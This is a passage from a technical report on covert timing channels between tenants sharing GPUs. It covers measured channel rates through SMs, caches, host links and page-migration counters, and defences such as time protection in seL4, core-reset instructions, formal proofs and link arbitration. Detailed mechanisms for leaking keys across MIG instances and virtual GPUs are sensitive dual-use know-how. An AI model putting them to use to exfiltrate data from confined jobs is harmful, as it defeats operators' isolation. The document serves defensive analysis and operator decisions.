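Han and Talbot give two reasons for the rise across generations: newer GPUs have more SMs, and each SM can use a shorter time slot before errors become frequent. The rates in the table match slots of 4 microseconds on the V100 and A100 and 3 microseconds on the H100. On these figures, the increase from the V100 to the A100 comes entirely from the number of SMs, since both that number and the rate grew by 35%. The H100 has 22% more SMs than the A100, and each carries a third more bits per second, which together account for the increase from 27 to 44.

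Han and Talbot also built a slower channel from the memory banks inside each SM, which provides a separate check on whether the total rate is the rate per SM times the number of SMs. On a single SM, the error rate stayed below 1% with slots of 7 microseconds on the V100, 6 on the A100 and 4 on the H100. Dividing the number of SMs by the slot length gives predicted totals of 11.4, 18 and 33 megabits a second. The measured totals were 11.4, 18 and 29.3, so the SMs behaved almost independently, except perhaps on the H100.

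The table shows that the record rose from 24 to 44 megabits a second because of a newer chip. On the V100, the 2021 channel is faster than the 2026 one, and none of these experiments tried the 2021 channel on an H100. Operators who replace old GPUs with larger ones can therefore make covert channels faster even if attackers learn nothing new.

### Correcting the H100 figure

Since up to 1% of the bits are wrong, 44 megabits a second is slightly more than the channel can deliver reliably. At an error probability of exactly 0.01, H(e) is 0.081, and the corrected rate is

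44 × (1 − 0.081) = 40.4 megabits a second.

This is still about 400,000 times the Orange Book's mark of 100 bits a second.

If the sender and receiver shared only some of the H100's SMs, their rate would fall proportionally. Eight shared SMs would give about 2.7 megabits a second, and one would give about 330 kilobits a second, or 3,300 times the Orange Book's mark. Sharing more SMs makes a large difference for large secrets, but a single SM could leak a 128-bit key in less than a millisecond.

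### What the placement of the programs leaves out

In all three experiments, the researchers controlled both programs and chose where they ran. Full overlap is plausible under MPS when the operator has not assigned separate SMs. Han and Talbot note that ordinary GPU programs spread over as many SMs as possible because NVIDIA recommends it for speed. But a real attacker may get a receiver onto only some of the right SMs.

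The senders in these experiments also did nothing but signal. The tampered library from the first section runs inside a job that serves a language model, and the job's owner would notice if the model stopped answering. If the library signalled only 1% of the time, it would still average 440 kilobits a second on an H100. A peak rate does not show how much more it could send without noticeably slowing the service.

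None of these results shows how fast a channel would be under a different form of sharing. Under time-slicing, for example, the two programs could not compete for the lookup units or a network link. Other experiments have found channels across MIG instances, as in *PAGE404* (2026), and between whole GPUs. Rates between whole GPUs range from tens of bits a second in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) to 3.95 megabytes a second in *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022).

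### What other programs would do to the rate

Naghibijouybari and colleagues first ran the sender and receiver alone, which they call the "best case scenario". They then added programs from a standard set of GPU benchmarks and still had no errors, because the sender and receiver had claimed so much of each SM's on-chip memory that no other program could start there. This also makes other users' work wait, which an operator might notice.

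Ahn and colleagues mention a similar strategy, but warn that their channel could become infeasible if a third program pushed the channel's data out of the L2 cache. They did not measure how much traffic that would take. Han and Talbot do not report testing their covert channels with other programs running.

The real rate on a busy GPU is therefore unknown, but only extreme noise would make the channel safe. If other programs disturbed Han and Talbot's channel so badly that 40% of the bits arrived wrong, the formula would still give 1.3 megabits a second, nearly 13,000 times the Orange Book's threshold. A practical code might achieve less, but an operator should still not rely on other programs to hide the signal, since an attacker can wait until those programs are idle.

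### Why faster channels may exist

Han and Talbot report the highest rate they reached with errors below 1%, but a faster setting might deliver more data despite more errors. For example, if halving the slot length raised the error rate to 10%, the raw rate would be 88 megabits a second and the reliable rate about 47, compared with 40 at the reported setting.

Raising a channel's raw rate can also lower its rate after error correction. For comparison, Ahn and colleagues list a channel through a CPU's last-level cache that carries 600 kilobits a second with errors below 1%, or 1.2 megabits a second with 22% errors. After correction, the slower setting delivers at least 551 kilobits a second and the faster one about 288. Finding the best setting requires measurements at many slot lengths.

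Ahn and colleagues also varied how much traffic the sender produced, so that each slot had four possible values instead of two. This made the channel about 1.6 times as fast but increased errors.

Other resources may be faster still. In 2017, Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that conflicts in an SM's memory banks slowed the program that caused them but had little measurable effect on its neighbour, and concluded that they were useless for a covert channel. Han and Talbot's slower channel, at up to 29.3 megabits a second, uses contention for the same kinds of banks. NVIDIA combined the L1 cache and the shared memory from the V100 onward, so the earlier result may have been correct for the GPUs of its time. But an operator who had relied on it to rule out the banks would have been wrong about the next generation.

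A protective feature can also open a covert channel. Repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an attack called Rowhammer. Newer chips therefore count the accesses to each bank (a section of the chip) and sometimes pause the bank to refresh the rows at risk. *Not so Refreshing* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a sender can trigger these pauses and a receiver can detect them, even though the two programs use different data. On NVIDIA's GeForce cards, one bank carried over 400 kilobits a second with 0.03% errors. Ten banks would match the record from 2017 if they worked independently. These cards use different memory from data-centre GPUs, but the standard for HBM3, one type of data-centre memory, includes the same protection.

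Other channels are so slow that a search for high rates would miss them. *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the parts of a GPU outside its computing cores and shows that MPS does not divide the video encoding and decoding engines. It also shows that a program can send information by varying how long it keeps the memory's clock frequency high. In tests on a desktop card, these times varied in steps of between half a second and four seconds. By the calculation for channels that signal by duration, steps of half a second give at most 2 bits a second. That is about 20 million times slower than the H100 channel, but above the 1 bit a second that was acceptable in most settings under the Orange Book.

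Han and Talbot are right to describe the load/store unit's remaining behaviour as "untested, not safe". They examined one part of the SM, on GPUs from 2022 or earlier, and found two new channels in it.

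## What it takes to eliminate timing channels

Researchers found the channels in the previous section by searching for them. An operator who closes only published channels remains exposed to the rest, and Lampson thought that nobody could list them all. A group of operating-system researchers centred on UNSW Sydney has instead tried to remove the sharing that timing channels depend on, which would also close channels that nobody has found.

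### Noninterference with a clock

To cover timing channels, noninterference has to count the moment at which each output arrives as part of what the receiver sees.

The receiver's observations form a list of pairs (y₁, t₁), (y₂, t₂) and so on, where y is what the receiver sees and t is when it sees it. A system eliminates timing channels from the sender to the receiver if the whole list is the same whatever the sender does. If the hardware adds random delays, the probability of each possible list must be the same whatever the sender does. The capacity is then zero, and unlike that of Millen's flip machine, it stays zero even if the attacker learns what everyone else is doing.

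Lipner's virtual time would meet this definition by hiding real time from the receiver. In *Time Protection* (2018), Ge, Chothia and colleagues consider that infeasible except in extremely constrained settings. They let the receiver keep an accurate clock and try to make the times it measures independent of the sender.

### Partition, reset and pad

Under their method, time protection, the operating system either gives each security domain its own part of a shared hardware resource or lets domains take turns using it and resets its state at every switch. Resetting cannot help when two domains use the resource at once, because there is no switch between them. A cache shared by several cores therefore needs spatial partitioning.

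The operating system can partition such a cache through its choice of memory pages. In a large cache, some of the address bits that select the cache set belong to the page number, so each page can occupy only certain sets, which define its "colour". If pages have size P, a cache of size S with w lines per set has S/(wP) colours. For example, a 1-megabyte cache with 16 lines per set and 4-kilobyte pages has 16 colours. If two domains receive pages of different colours, neither can push the other's data out of the cache.

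A first-level cache of 32 kilobytes with eight lines per set has only one colour, so the system has to reset it. The system also has to reset other state inside a core, such as the branch predictor, which uses a program's past jumps to guess the next one.

The reset can itself become a channel. Before clearing a data cache, the processor has to write any modified lines back to memory, and this takes longer if the sender modified more of them. The system must therefore pad the reset to the longest time it could take. The sender must not be able to shorten its turn either, so the next domain starts only after the full time slice and the padded reset.

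Domains also share the operating system's kernel. Its code and data occupy cache lines, and a sender can choose which lines by choosing which system calls to make. Ge and colleagues give each domain a copy of the kernel in memory of that domain's colours. The copies must still share a little data, which the kernel must access in a way that doesn't depend on the sender. A sender could also start a device operation that interrupts the receiver later, so the system blocks each domain's interrupts while another domain runs.

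### What the tests on seL4 found

Ge and colleagues built this into an experimental version of seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Machine-checked proofs already showed that the standard version had no storage channels through any state the kernel knows about. The researchers ran their tests on a Haswell-generation Intel Core i7 and an Arm Cortex-A9.

They measured each channel by its mutual information per exchange, in millibits (thousandths of a bit). Noise alone produces a small apparent leak, so they randomly shuffled the receiver's measurements among the sender's inputs and recalculated the leakage, repeating this 100 times. This gave a noise limit, and they counted a result above it as evidence of a real leak. The table gives the limits in brackets.

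| Shared state | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| L1 instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| Store of recent address translations | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch predictor: jump targets | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch predictor: history | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
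| L2 cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

The Intel L2 cache still leaked even though the two domains used different colours. Ge and colleagues blame the prefetcher, which uses a program's earlier accesses to load data before the program needs it. Software could not reset the prefetcher's stored state. Switching it off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, still above that test's noise limit of 4.1. The Intel chip also had no instruction for clearing just the L1 caches. The kernel had to push out their old contents by reading and jumping through buffers the size of the caches, which works only if the cache replaces its lines as the programmers assume. This workaround probably explains the small excess for the instruction cache.

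Giving programs separate colours isn't enough, because they can still communicate through a shared kernel. A sender that made one of three system calls, or none, transmitted 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits a second. Separate kernels reduced this to 0.6 millibits. Padding was also necessary. On the Arm chip, the varying length of the reset carried 1.4 bits per exchange until padding brought the result within the noise limit.

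These measurements are better at revealing channels than at ruling them out. Ge and colleagues treat anything below 1 millibit as closed or negligible, but 1 millibit per exchange, with an exchange every 2 milliseconds, is 0.5 bits a second. That is five times the Orange Book's recommended threshold for making channels auditable, and enough to leak a 128-bit key in just over four minutes. In the Arm test of jump targets, the noise limit with protection was about ten times the original leak, so the test could not show whether protection closed the channel.

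The protection added little overhead. Switching domains took about 30 microseconds on either chip before padding, or 0.3% of a 10-millisecond time slice. Clearing the entire cache hierarchy instead took 271 microseconds on the Intel chip and 414 on the Arm. With only half the cache, most programs in a standard benchmark set slowed by less than 2%, though one slowed by 6.5% on the Arm chip. A few ran faster beside an attacking program than they had without protection, because the attacker could no longer evict their data.

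All this applies to domains that take turns running. For confinement, Ge and colleagues require that only one domain run at a time, because programs on different cores can signal through the memory bus. Intel processors can limit each core's share of memory bandwidth, but only approximately, which leaves a channel. For public clouds, where tenants run at the same time, the researchers aim to stop only side channels, reasoning that a malicious program in a cloud can send data over the network anyway. That reasoning does not apply to a job behind a strict firewall.

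### An instruction that resets the core

Ge and colleagues had found that operating systems needed a better way to reset processors. The group could add one to CVA6, an open-source processor core that uses the RISC-V instruction set. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (2020) proposed a "temporal fence", an instruction called fence.t that an operating system executes at each switch between domains. Marking every cache line as empty was not enough, so the fence had to clear more of the core's state.

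In *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022), Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues showed how much more it takes by comparing several resets. The table gives the results for a data cache that writes every change to memory immediately.

| Reset at each switch | Leak, in millibits per exchange (noise limit) | Length of a switch, in cycles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,629 (0.5) | 1,243 |
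| Software only, with existing instructions | 1,165 (0.5) | 40,650 |
| Caches, address translations and branch predictors | 10.7 (1.6) | 4,073 |
| The same, plus smaller parts found by inspection | 248.4 (10.0) | 4,067 |
| Everything except what programs need to continue | 21.9 (27.8) | 4,125 |

The basic fence failed to clear some parts of the core, such as the pseudo-random number generator that chooses which cache line to replace. The researchers found several such parts and cleared them too, but a channel still appeared in some runs. Simulation revealed two causes. The reset signal reached different parts of the core in different cycles, so information could pass from a part not yet reset to one that had been. The unit that handles cache misses could also hold a request through the reset and then leave a trace of it in the cleared state. Carefully listing the vulnerable parts was not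 enough to close the channel, even though the researchers had the core's complete source code.

The last version, which they call a microreset, instead clears every register in the core by default, and the designers list only the exceptions, such as the registers that hold a program's own values. The fence saves the address of the next instruction, writes modified cache lines back to memory, waits for pending memory operations to finish, clears the caches' memory arrays, resets the registers and continues. It also pads the whole switch to a fixed length. Without padding, the reset made the leak worse for caches that hold back their writes, because the sender could vary the reset's duration so precisely that the channel came close to the test's 8-bit maximum.

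Resetting the registers takes 16 cycles, but writing back a cache full of modified data takes 18,646, so the switch must be padded to 22,000 cycles. At 1 gigahertz and 1,000 switches a second, this takes up about 2.1% of the processor's time, or 0.3% with the cache in the table. The extra circuits occupy well under 1% of the core's area.

Wistoff and colleagues conclude that the microreset closed every channel they tested. One of the ten results was just above its noise limit (13.5 millibits against 13.4), which is unsurprising in ten tests with a 95% threshold. But the noise limits are again high. The limit for the data cache was 27.8 millibits per exchange, or about 14 bits a second at the paper's example rate of 500 exchanges a second, and the test could have missed a channel slower than that.

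CVA6 executes instructions in order, whereas faster processors reorder them and hold much more hidden state. In *fence.t.s* (2024), Wistoff, Heiser and Benini adapted the fence to such a core, the OpenC910, with some software support. They report full protection against timing channels with a 1.0% loss of performance.

### Proving that no channel remains

If measurement can't establish elimination, a proof might. It seems to require a model of exactly how long each instruction takes, which manufacturers don't publish and which would be too complex to reason about. Heiser, Klein and Murray (2019), in *Can We Prove Time Protection?*, argued that exact durations are unnecessary. Let each step of the receiver take a time

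Δt = f(r, p, c),

where r is the receiver's own program and data, p is its part of the partitioned hardware and c is the state that the system resets at each switch. The function f must be deterministic but can remain unknown. When the receiver's turn begins, c has a fixed value, p depends only on the receiver's own past, and padding has fixed the starting time. The first step therefore takes the same time whatever the sender did, and leaves p and c in a state that doesn't depend on the sender either. The same reasoning applies to the second step and every later one.

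The proof then only has to show that the system partitions, resets and pads correctly, which existing methods for storage channels can handle. Sison, Buckley and colleagues, in *Formalising the prevention of microarchitectural timing channels by operating systems*, turned the idea into a formal definition that a computer can check. Buckley, Sison and colleagues connected it to a model of seL4 in *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023).

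Processors reorder memory accesses, so nobody knows their exact sequence. Buckley and colleagues instead track a set of "touched addresses", which contains everything the kernel might access during a domain's turn. If all of these addresses lie within the domain's own partition, the order of accesses does not matter. They prove that if confidentiality holds in seL4's model when this set is included, the set always stays within the right partition, and the kernel carries out each switch correctly, then no secret reaches any hardware state that the next domain can observe.

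The theorem also depends on these assumptions about the hardware:

- Everything in the hardware that can affect timing is either state that the system can reset or state that it can partition.
- One operation returns all state inside the core to a fixed value, and its duration depends only on that state.
- Colouring really separates the shared caches, so the time of an access there depends only on data competing for the same cache space.
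- While a domain runs, what the hardware does depends only on the resettable state, the domain's own partition, any cache space used by shared kernel data, and the clock.
- The hardware can wait until a set time after the timer interrupt, and someone can establish the longest time a switch may take, even if another interrupt or a system call arrives just before it.
- The system uses a single core and runs one thread on it at a time.

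The model leaves out memory controllers, the connections between cores, and physical effects such as heat and power use. It also covers only domains that are never allowed to communicate.

While attempting the proof, Buckley and colleagues found a mistake that measurements had not revealed. Ge and colleagues had tried to put the kernel's remaining shared data into a known cache state by reading all of it at each switch. This doesn't work without knowing how the cache chooses lines to replace, and Buckley and colleagues concluded that no sequence of ordinary reads and writes can reliably do it. Their version keeps almost no shared data, and the kernel always accesses what remains in the same order.

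### How far the proofs have come by 2026

The theorem concerns an abstract model of seL4, but the processor runs machine code compiled from C. To carry the result over, the proof has to show separately that the C code touches no addresses beyond those in the model. Showing that the code behaves as the model allows is not enough, because the model can allow code that leaks secrets. For example, if the model allows a function to return any whole number, code that returns a secret key satisfies the model, since a key is a whole number. Liang (2025) works on this step in a thesis, *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*.

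It is not finished, and neither is the proof for the abstract model. In *Where are we with Time Protection?*, a talk from September 2026, Sison reported that tracking the touched addresses had caused more than 685 breakages in seL4's existing proofs, on top of those the group had already repaired. Many of these proofs assume that reading memory changes nothing, but each read now added to the set of touched addresses. The group has switched to a fixed set of permitted addresses for each domain and is proving that the kernel never holds a reference outside that set.

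Allowing communication in only one direction creates further problems. Suppose domain S may send data to domain T through shared memory, but T must not send anything back. When T reads the data, it can push some of S's lines out of the shared cache, and S can detect this. According to Sison, copying the data between separate buffers closes the channel but adds roughly 19 to 34% overhead per page. The researchers are now working with a RISC-V system whose last-level cache has hardware partitions that the kernel can clear individually, and are adding the padding this requires.

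### What the hardware maker has to guarantee

Time protection does not need a list of channels. Resetting the branch predictor between turns stops every way of signalling through its contents, including ones nobody has thought of. But the first assumption of the proof requires a complete account of the hardware. If the system fails to reset or partition even one buffer that affects timing, the theorem no longer applies, and a sender may be able to use that buffer. Clearing a cache, for example, wouldn't reset the memory clock that Miao and colleagues used for signalling on a GPU.

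A chip maker is much better placed to give this account than Lampson's system designer was, because it has the complete design and can clear everything by default, as in the microreset. Lampson's designer had to foresee what programs might do with a machine. Nobody but the chip maker can clear everything this way. Even with control of all the software, Ge and colleagues could not reset Intel's prefetcher.

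The maker would not have to publish how its predictors work. Heiser and colleagues ask for an extended contract between hardware and software that states only which resources the system must partition, which it must reset, and how to do both. A maker could promise that one instruction returns the whole core to a fixed state and keep the rest of the design secret. Customers would have to trust that promise, because the tests described above can miss leaks of several bits a second.

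A proof about the chip's design could provide better evidence. *Granite* (2026) presents a method for proving that a processor's detailed design affects timing only in ways a written contract permits. Such contracts mainly protect honest software, whose author can avoid operations whose timing the contract allows to vary, but a malicious sender would choose those operations. For confinement, the contract would also have to guarantee the resets and partitions, and the proof would have to extend beyond the processor core to everything the domains share.

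## Whether a GPU cluster can be divided completely enough

NVIDIA does not list what two MIG instances still share, so an operator applying time protection to a GPU has to rely largely on researchers' findings. The operator can make tenants take turns, partition each GPU, or give each tenant whole GPUs or whole servers. To choose, the operator needs to know what tenants still share under each option, how fast researchers have sent data through those shared resources, and how much computing capacity the option wastes.

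### Taking turns on one GPU

If an operator divided a GPU completely by time, tenants would take turns, and only one tenant's work would be on the chip during each turn. When a turn ended, the system would stop that tenant's kernels and transfers, clear everything they left behind, and start the next tenant at a time fixed in advance.

The system has to interrupt running kernels partway through, which is called preemption, because if it waited for them to finish, a sender could signal by choosing a longer kernel. It also has to save their registers and on-chip memory so that they can resume later. The table estimates how long such a switch would take on an H100.

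| Step | Data to move | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Save the first tenant's registers and on-chip memory | 68 megabytes | 23 microseconds |
| Write back an L2 cache full of modified data | 50 megabytes | 17 microseconds |
| Load the second tenant's registers and on-chip memory | 68 megabytes | 23 microseconds |
| If needed, move the first tenant's device memory to the host | 80 gigabytes | 1.4 seconds |
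| If needed, move the second tenant's device memory in | 80 gigabytes | 1.4 seconds |

These times are calculated, not measured. The calculation assumes 512 kilobytes of registers and on-chip memory in each of the 132 SMs. It uses a round figure of 3 terabytes a second for device memory, whose speed varies between versions of the H100, and 58 gigabytes a second for the host link. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* reports that host link speed for a server with newer NVIDIA GPUs, on which a language model was streaming its weights from host memory.

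If both tenants' data fit in device memory together, the switch takes about 62 microseconds. The worst case must be longer, because memory seldom runs at full speed and a sender can choose access patterns that slow it down. If the operator pads every switch to 500 microseconds, eight times the estimate, and turns last 10 milliseconds, switching wastes about 5% of the GPU's time. The second tenant also starts with an empty cache, and refilling it from memory takes at least another 17 microseconds.

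Flushing the cache has become slower even though memory has become faster. The P100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU from 2016, has 4 megabytes of L2 cache and a memory bandwidth of 732 gigabytes a second, according to *Spy in the GPU-box*. Dividing the cache size by the bandwidth gives a flush time of 5.5 microseconds, about a third of the H100's.

Swapping device memory takes far longer. If each tenant needs all 80 gigabytes, a switch takes 2.8 seconds, or 1.4 if the link can copy one tenant's data out while copying the next tenant's in. At 2.8 seconds per switch, each turn would have to last about 25 seconds to keep the loss to a tenth of the GPU's time. That may be acceptable for training, but someone chatting with a language model will not wait 25 seconds for another tenant's turn to end. Time division therefore wastes little time when tenants' models are small, but it is close to useless for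 interactive services whose models fill the GPU.

The estimate also leaves out state that a cache flush does not reset, such as the memory clock that Miao and colleagues used for signalling. An operator would have to keep that clock at a fixed frequency as well.

### What virtual GPUs leave shared

Commercial time-sharing is much less strict. NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, vGPU, gives each virtual machine its own part of the device memory and lets the machines take turns on the compute engines. Side, Yao and Zhang explain in *LockedDown* that the turns can vary in length and that the machines do not take turns on the copy engines. Two virtual machines can therefore compete for the link to the host while only one of them is computing.

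On a Quadro RTX 6000, the sender copies 128 kilobytes to the GPU to send a 1 and waits to send a 0. The receiver repeatedly copies 32 kilobytes and times each copy. Both programs keep their data in page-locked memory, which the operating system does not move. The copy engine can therefore read the data directly, and a single program can use 77% of the link's bandwidth. Ordinary memory needs an extra copy on the host, which limits a program to about 30%, too little for a dependable signal.

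The channel carried 64 kilobits a second on the RTX 6000 and 20 on a V100, with error rates below 1%. When three other virtual machines trained image-recognition models on the same GPU, the rates fell only to 60 and 18, with about 4% errors. Side and colleagues then added synchronisation and ran a benchmark that can use up to 80% of the link's bandwidth. Under that load, the channel ran at 88 kilobits a second, but 16% of the bits were wrong. That is equivalent to about 33 kilobits a second of reliable data, by the formula for the binary symmetric channel.

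They also tried to run the 2017 channels of Naghibijouybari and colleagues between virtual GPUs, but none worked. Only the L2 cache channel worked within a single virtual machine. Taking turns on the compute engines therefore seems to remove most of the fast channels inside the chip, although one failed attempt by other researchers is weak evidence that nobody could succeed. To close the host-link channel as well, the system would have to stop one tenant's transfers while another computes, and operators would lose the overlap between copying and computing that keeps a GPU busy.

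### Partitions inside one GPU

MIG avoids these delays by letting tenants run at the same time on separate parts of the GPU. Its main drawback is that one tenant cannot use capacity that another leaves idle. Some capacity also goes unassigned. If an operator divides a 40-gigabyte A100 into seven of the smallest instances, each gets 5 gigabytes of memory, and the remaining 5 gigabytes go unused.

Researchers have found that the instances still share several components. One is the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), where the GPU caches recent translations from program addresses to physical memory locations. According to *PAGE404*, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2023 that MIG instances share the last level of this cache. Wang and Oswald report that instances share it on both the A100 and the H100, and that it has been used as a covert channel between them. A sender can access enough pages to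 evict the receiver's translations, which slows the receiver's next access.

The host link is another shared resource. Miao and colleagues re-examined how the GPU allocates bandwidth on this link and built covert and side channels that bypass MIG without administrator rights. According to *PAGE404*, Gu and colleagues found in 2026 that some information leaks even between cache partitions when programs use memory barriers, instructions that make a program wait for its earlier memory operations to finish.

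### The page-migration channels in PAGE404

The most detailed measurements across MIG instances come from the GH200, which combines a GPU of the H100's generation and a 72-core Arm processor in one module. The GPU can read the host's memory directly, but it reads its own memory faster, so the hardware counts how often the GPU accesses each region of host memory. When a count reaches 256, it notifies NVIDIA's driver, which moves the most recently accessed 64-kilobyte page into the GPU's memory.

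*PAGE404* tested whether MIG instances share these counters. One program accessed a page 254 times and stopped. A second program then accessed many other pages, after which the first made its last two accesses. If the page did not move, the second program's accesses had taken over the page's counter. The number of pages needed to do this reliably was the same whether or not the two programs were in separate MIG instances, so dividing the GPU had made no difference.

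Further tests showed that the whole GPU has 256 counters in eight sets of 32. Each counter covers 2 megabytes of physical memory, and the address determines its set. The researchers modified NVIDIA's driver to work this out, which a tenant could not do. The attack itself needs only ordinary permissions, because a tenant can request a continuous 512-megabyte block of memory, which always contains addresses for all 256 counters.

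To receive a bit, the receiver accesses one of its own pages almost 256 times and pauses. The sender sends a 1 by accessing 32 pages in the same counter set, which pushes out the receiver's count, and sends a 0 by doing nothing. The receiver then makes its remaining accesses and times one more read. If the read is fast, the page has moved to GPU memory and the bit was 0, while a slow read means the count had restarted and the bit was 1. The two programs do not need to agree on a counter set, since the sender has time to fill all eight while the receiver waits.

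This channel carried 8,500 bits a second with 1.5% errors using one set, and 15,500 with about 5% errors using two. After correction for errors, that is roughly 7,500 and 11,000 reliable bits a second. The second set added less than the first because the receiver's page moves began to compete with each other in the driver.

A page that has moved cannot be used to signal again until it returns to host memory, so the receiver uses a new page for each bit. It also skips every other page, because the driver would otherwise start moving neighbouring pages in advance. At 8,500 bits a second, the receiver uses about 1.1 gigabytes of its address space every second. Sending a key uses only 17 megabytes, but for a long message the receiver would have to spend time moving pages back.

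The driver, which all tenants on the machine share, provides a separate channel. It queues requests to move pages with other memory faults, and it may also have to wait for locks that ordinary memory operations hold. The sender signals by giving the driver work, and the receiver measures how long its own page takes to move. The channel carried 8,100 bits a second with 4% errors, but the message got through in only about half of the runs because the sender could not control the amount of contention precisely.

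These results apply to the GH200. An H100 in an ordinary server is less closely connected to its processor, and the conference's reviewers said it was unclear whether the attacks would work on other architectures. On the GH200, however, the researchers gave each of the two tenants its own MIG instance and container, which was the strongest separation available. NVIDIA does not support vGPU on Arm machines, so the tenants could not have separate drivers.

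Separate drivers might not be enough anyway. *PAGE404* warns that the program coordinating them could become the new point of contention. It also cites Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, who detected page faults across MIG instances even when the instances belonged to separate virtual GPUs.

### Whether anyone has fixed these channels

*PAGE404* still describes the last-level TLB as shared and mentions no fix for it or the host link. Separating a TLB probably requires changing the chip, which would not help operators who already own A100s and H100s.

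For the page-migration counters, the researchers propose giving each MIG instance its own set. The eight sets would be enough, since there are at most seven instances. Operators might not need new hardware, because a page's physical address determines which counter set it uses. The operating system could in principle colour host memory, as it does for a CPU cache, and give each tenant only addresses that belong to its own sets. Tenants could no longer use the 512-megabyte blocks, because each block contains every colour, and the channel through the driver would remain.

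NVIDIA has given no sign that it will make such a change. It acknowledged the findings but told the researchers that it does not consider them a security issue, because the leakage is coarse-grained and untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between chips. The researchers replied that their attack does not require tenants to share a physical NVLink connection. They added that in systems with several GH200s, tenants can also affect each other through the driver.

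NVIDIA's first reason has some force against the side channels in the paper. A spy could use delays in page migration to identify which of 20 language models a neighbour was running, with up to 94% accuracy, and to estimate how many tokens one small model had processed, to within 4.6 on average. It could not read the prompt or the answer, and the reviewers wrote that an attack which recovered them would have made the paper stronger. But coarse leakage is still a risk when a sender cooperates, because the sender can encode the exact bits of a key in coarse events, and at 7,500 bits a second a 128-bit key takes 17 milliseconds to send.

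The second reason is harder to assess because NVIDIA's statement is so short. If NVIDIA means that the channel needs a shared NVLink cable, the experiments contradict it. NVIDIA may instead mean that operators should not put tenants who distrust each other on one GH200. That would be sensible advice, but in giving it NVIDIA would concede that MIG does not confine a program on this machine. The researchers read NVIDIA's documents as advertising complete, hardware-enforced isolation, and a customer could easily read them the same way.

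### What confidential computing and cloud promises cover

Confidential computing, a set of processor features that protect a tenant's data from the operator of the machine, closes a covert channel only if it happens to forbid the sharing that the channel uses. Wang and Oswald describe the H100's version as combining memory encryption with isolated execution contexts, and they consider the remaining risks of extending such protection to GPUs uncertain. Encryption hides what a memory location contains, but a neighbour can still time its own accesses. The tampered library also runs inside the protected environment, where it can read the unencrypted key.

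Cloud customers face a similar problem with the word "isolation". The public guides from NVIDIA, Google Cloud, AWS and Red Hat described in the first section cover performance, memory protection and faults. A provider can keep every promise about these while two tenants exchange thousands of bits a second. To promise confinement, the contract would have to name covert channels and state a limit on their combined capacity in bits per second.

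### Dividing the links

Time-slicing and MIG both leave the host link shared. A link has no contents to partition or reset, so the remaining option is to strictly control when each tenant may send. The component that decides this is called an arbiter. An ordinary arbiter lets a request through as soon as the link is free. This is efficient, but it allows each tenant to detect the other's traffic as a delay in its own.

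With fixed time slots, the arbiter gives each tenant every *k*th slot, where *k* is the number of tenants, and leaves a slot empty if its owner has nothing to send. A tenant's delay then depends only on its own traffic and the clock, so the link satisfies the timing version of noninterference.

Fixed time slots waste considerable bandwidth. If seven MIG instances share a host link of 58 gigabytes a second in equal slots, each gets 8.3 gigabytes a second, even when the other six are idle. Filling a 5-gigabyte instance with a new model then takes 0.6 seconds, compared with 0.09 seconds if the instance could use the whole link.

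On a network with several routers, a packet can wait for its time slot at each one. With four tenants, a packet that arrives at a random moment waits 1.5 slots on average at each router, or nine slots over six routers. A design called SurfNoC reduces this wait by staggering the schedules, so that a packet sent in its slot at one router reaches the next just as its slot begins there. Kar, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Timing-Based NoC Side-Channel Attacks With LLC Remapping*, simulated both methods on a processor with a 16-router network. Simple time slots slowed a standard set of programs by 17.35%, and SurfNoC by 11.70%.

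Kar and colleagues' own method has an overhead of 7.38%. It encrypts each memory address to choose which slice of the shared cache will hold the data, and changes the encryption key after any slice has received 1,000 accesses. An attacker therefore cannot predict for long which parts of the network a victim's traffic will use. This reduced the variance of the contention by 92%, but they acknowledge that an attacker who targets all slices equally could still learn something with enough attempts. Remapping also makes a covert channel noisier but does not close it, because a cooperating sender can load every slice at once, and the receiver then does not need to know where the traffic goes.

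They also state that neither time slots nor SurfNoC entirely eliminates contention, although SurfNoC's designers call it provably non-interfering. Both claims may be true of different parts of the machine. Time slots can separate traffic on the network, but packets from two tenants may still queue for the same cache slice when they arrive.

These slowdowns are probably a poor guide to GPUs. A GPU has thousands of other threads to run while one waits, so it should tolerate the extra delay of time slots better than a conventional processor. But GPU programs depend more on bandwidth, and fixed slots prevent a program from using most of it when its neighbours are idle.

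An arbiter can also prevent leaks in one direction only, by always letting the tenant without secrets go first. That tenant's traffic never waits for the other tenant's, so it learns nothing from delays on that link. The link wastes no slots, but the tenant with secrets may wait indefinitely. The method fails when both tenants hold secrets and either may contain a sender, as they might in a commercial cluster.

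### Giving each tenant whole GPUs

Tenants with separate GPUs do not share SMs, but *Spy in the GPU-box* showed that they can share an L2 cache. The experiments used a DGX-1, an NVIDIA server with eight P100s connected by NVLink. A program on one GPU can allocate memory on another that is directly linked to it, and the GPU that owns the memory caches the data in its own L2. The receiver, running on GPU B, can therefore fill part of GPU A's cache without running anything on GPU A.

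The sender on GPU A then signals as in the cache exchange described earlier, and the receiver times its reads across the link. A read takes about 630 cycles if the data is still in the cache and 950 if it is not. The researchers report a rate of 3.95 megabytes a second, with 1.3% errors, when the channel uses four cache sets in parallel.

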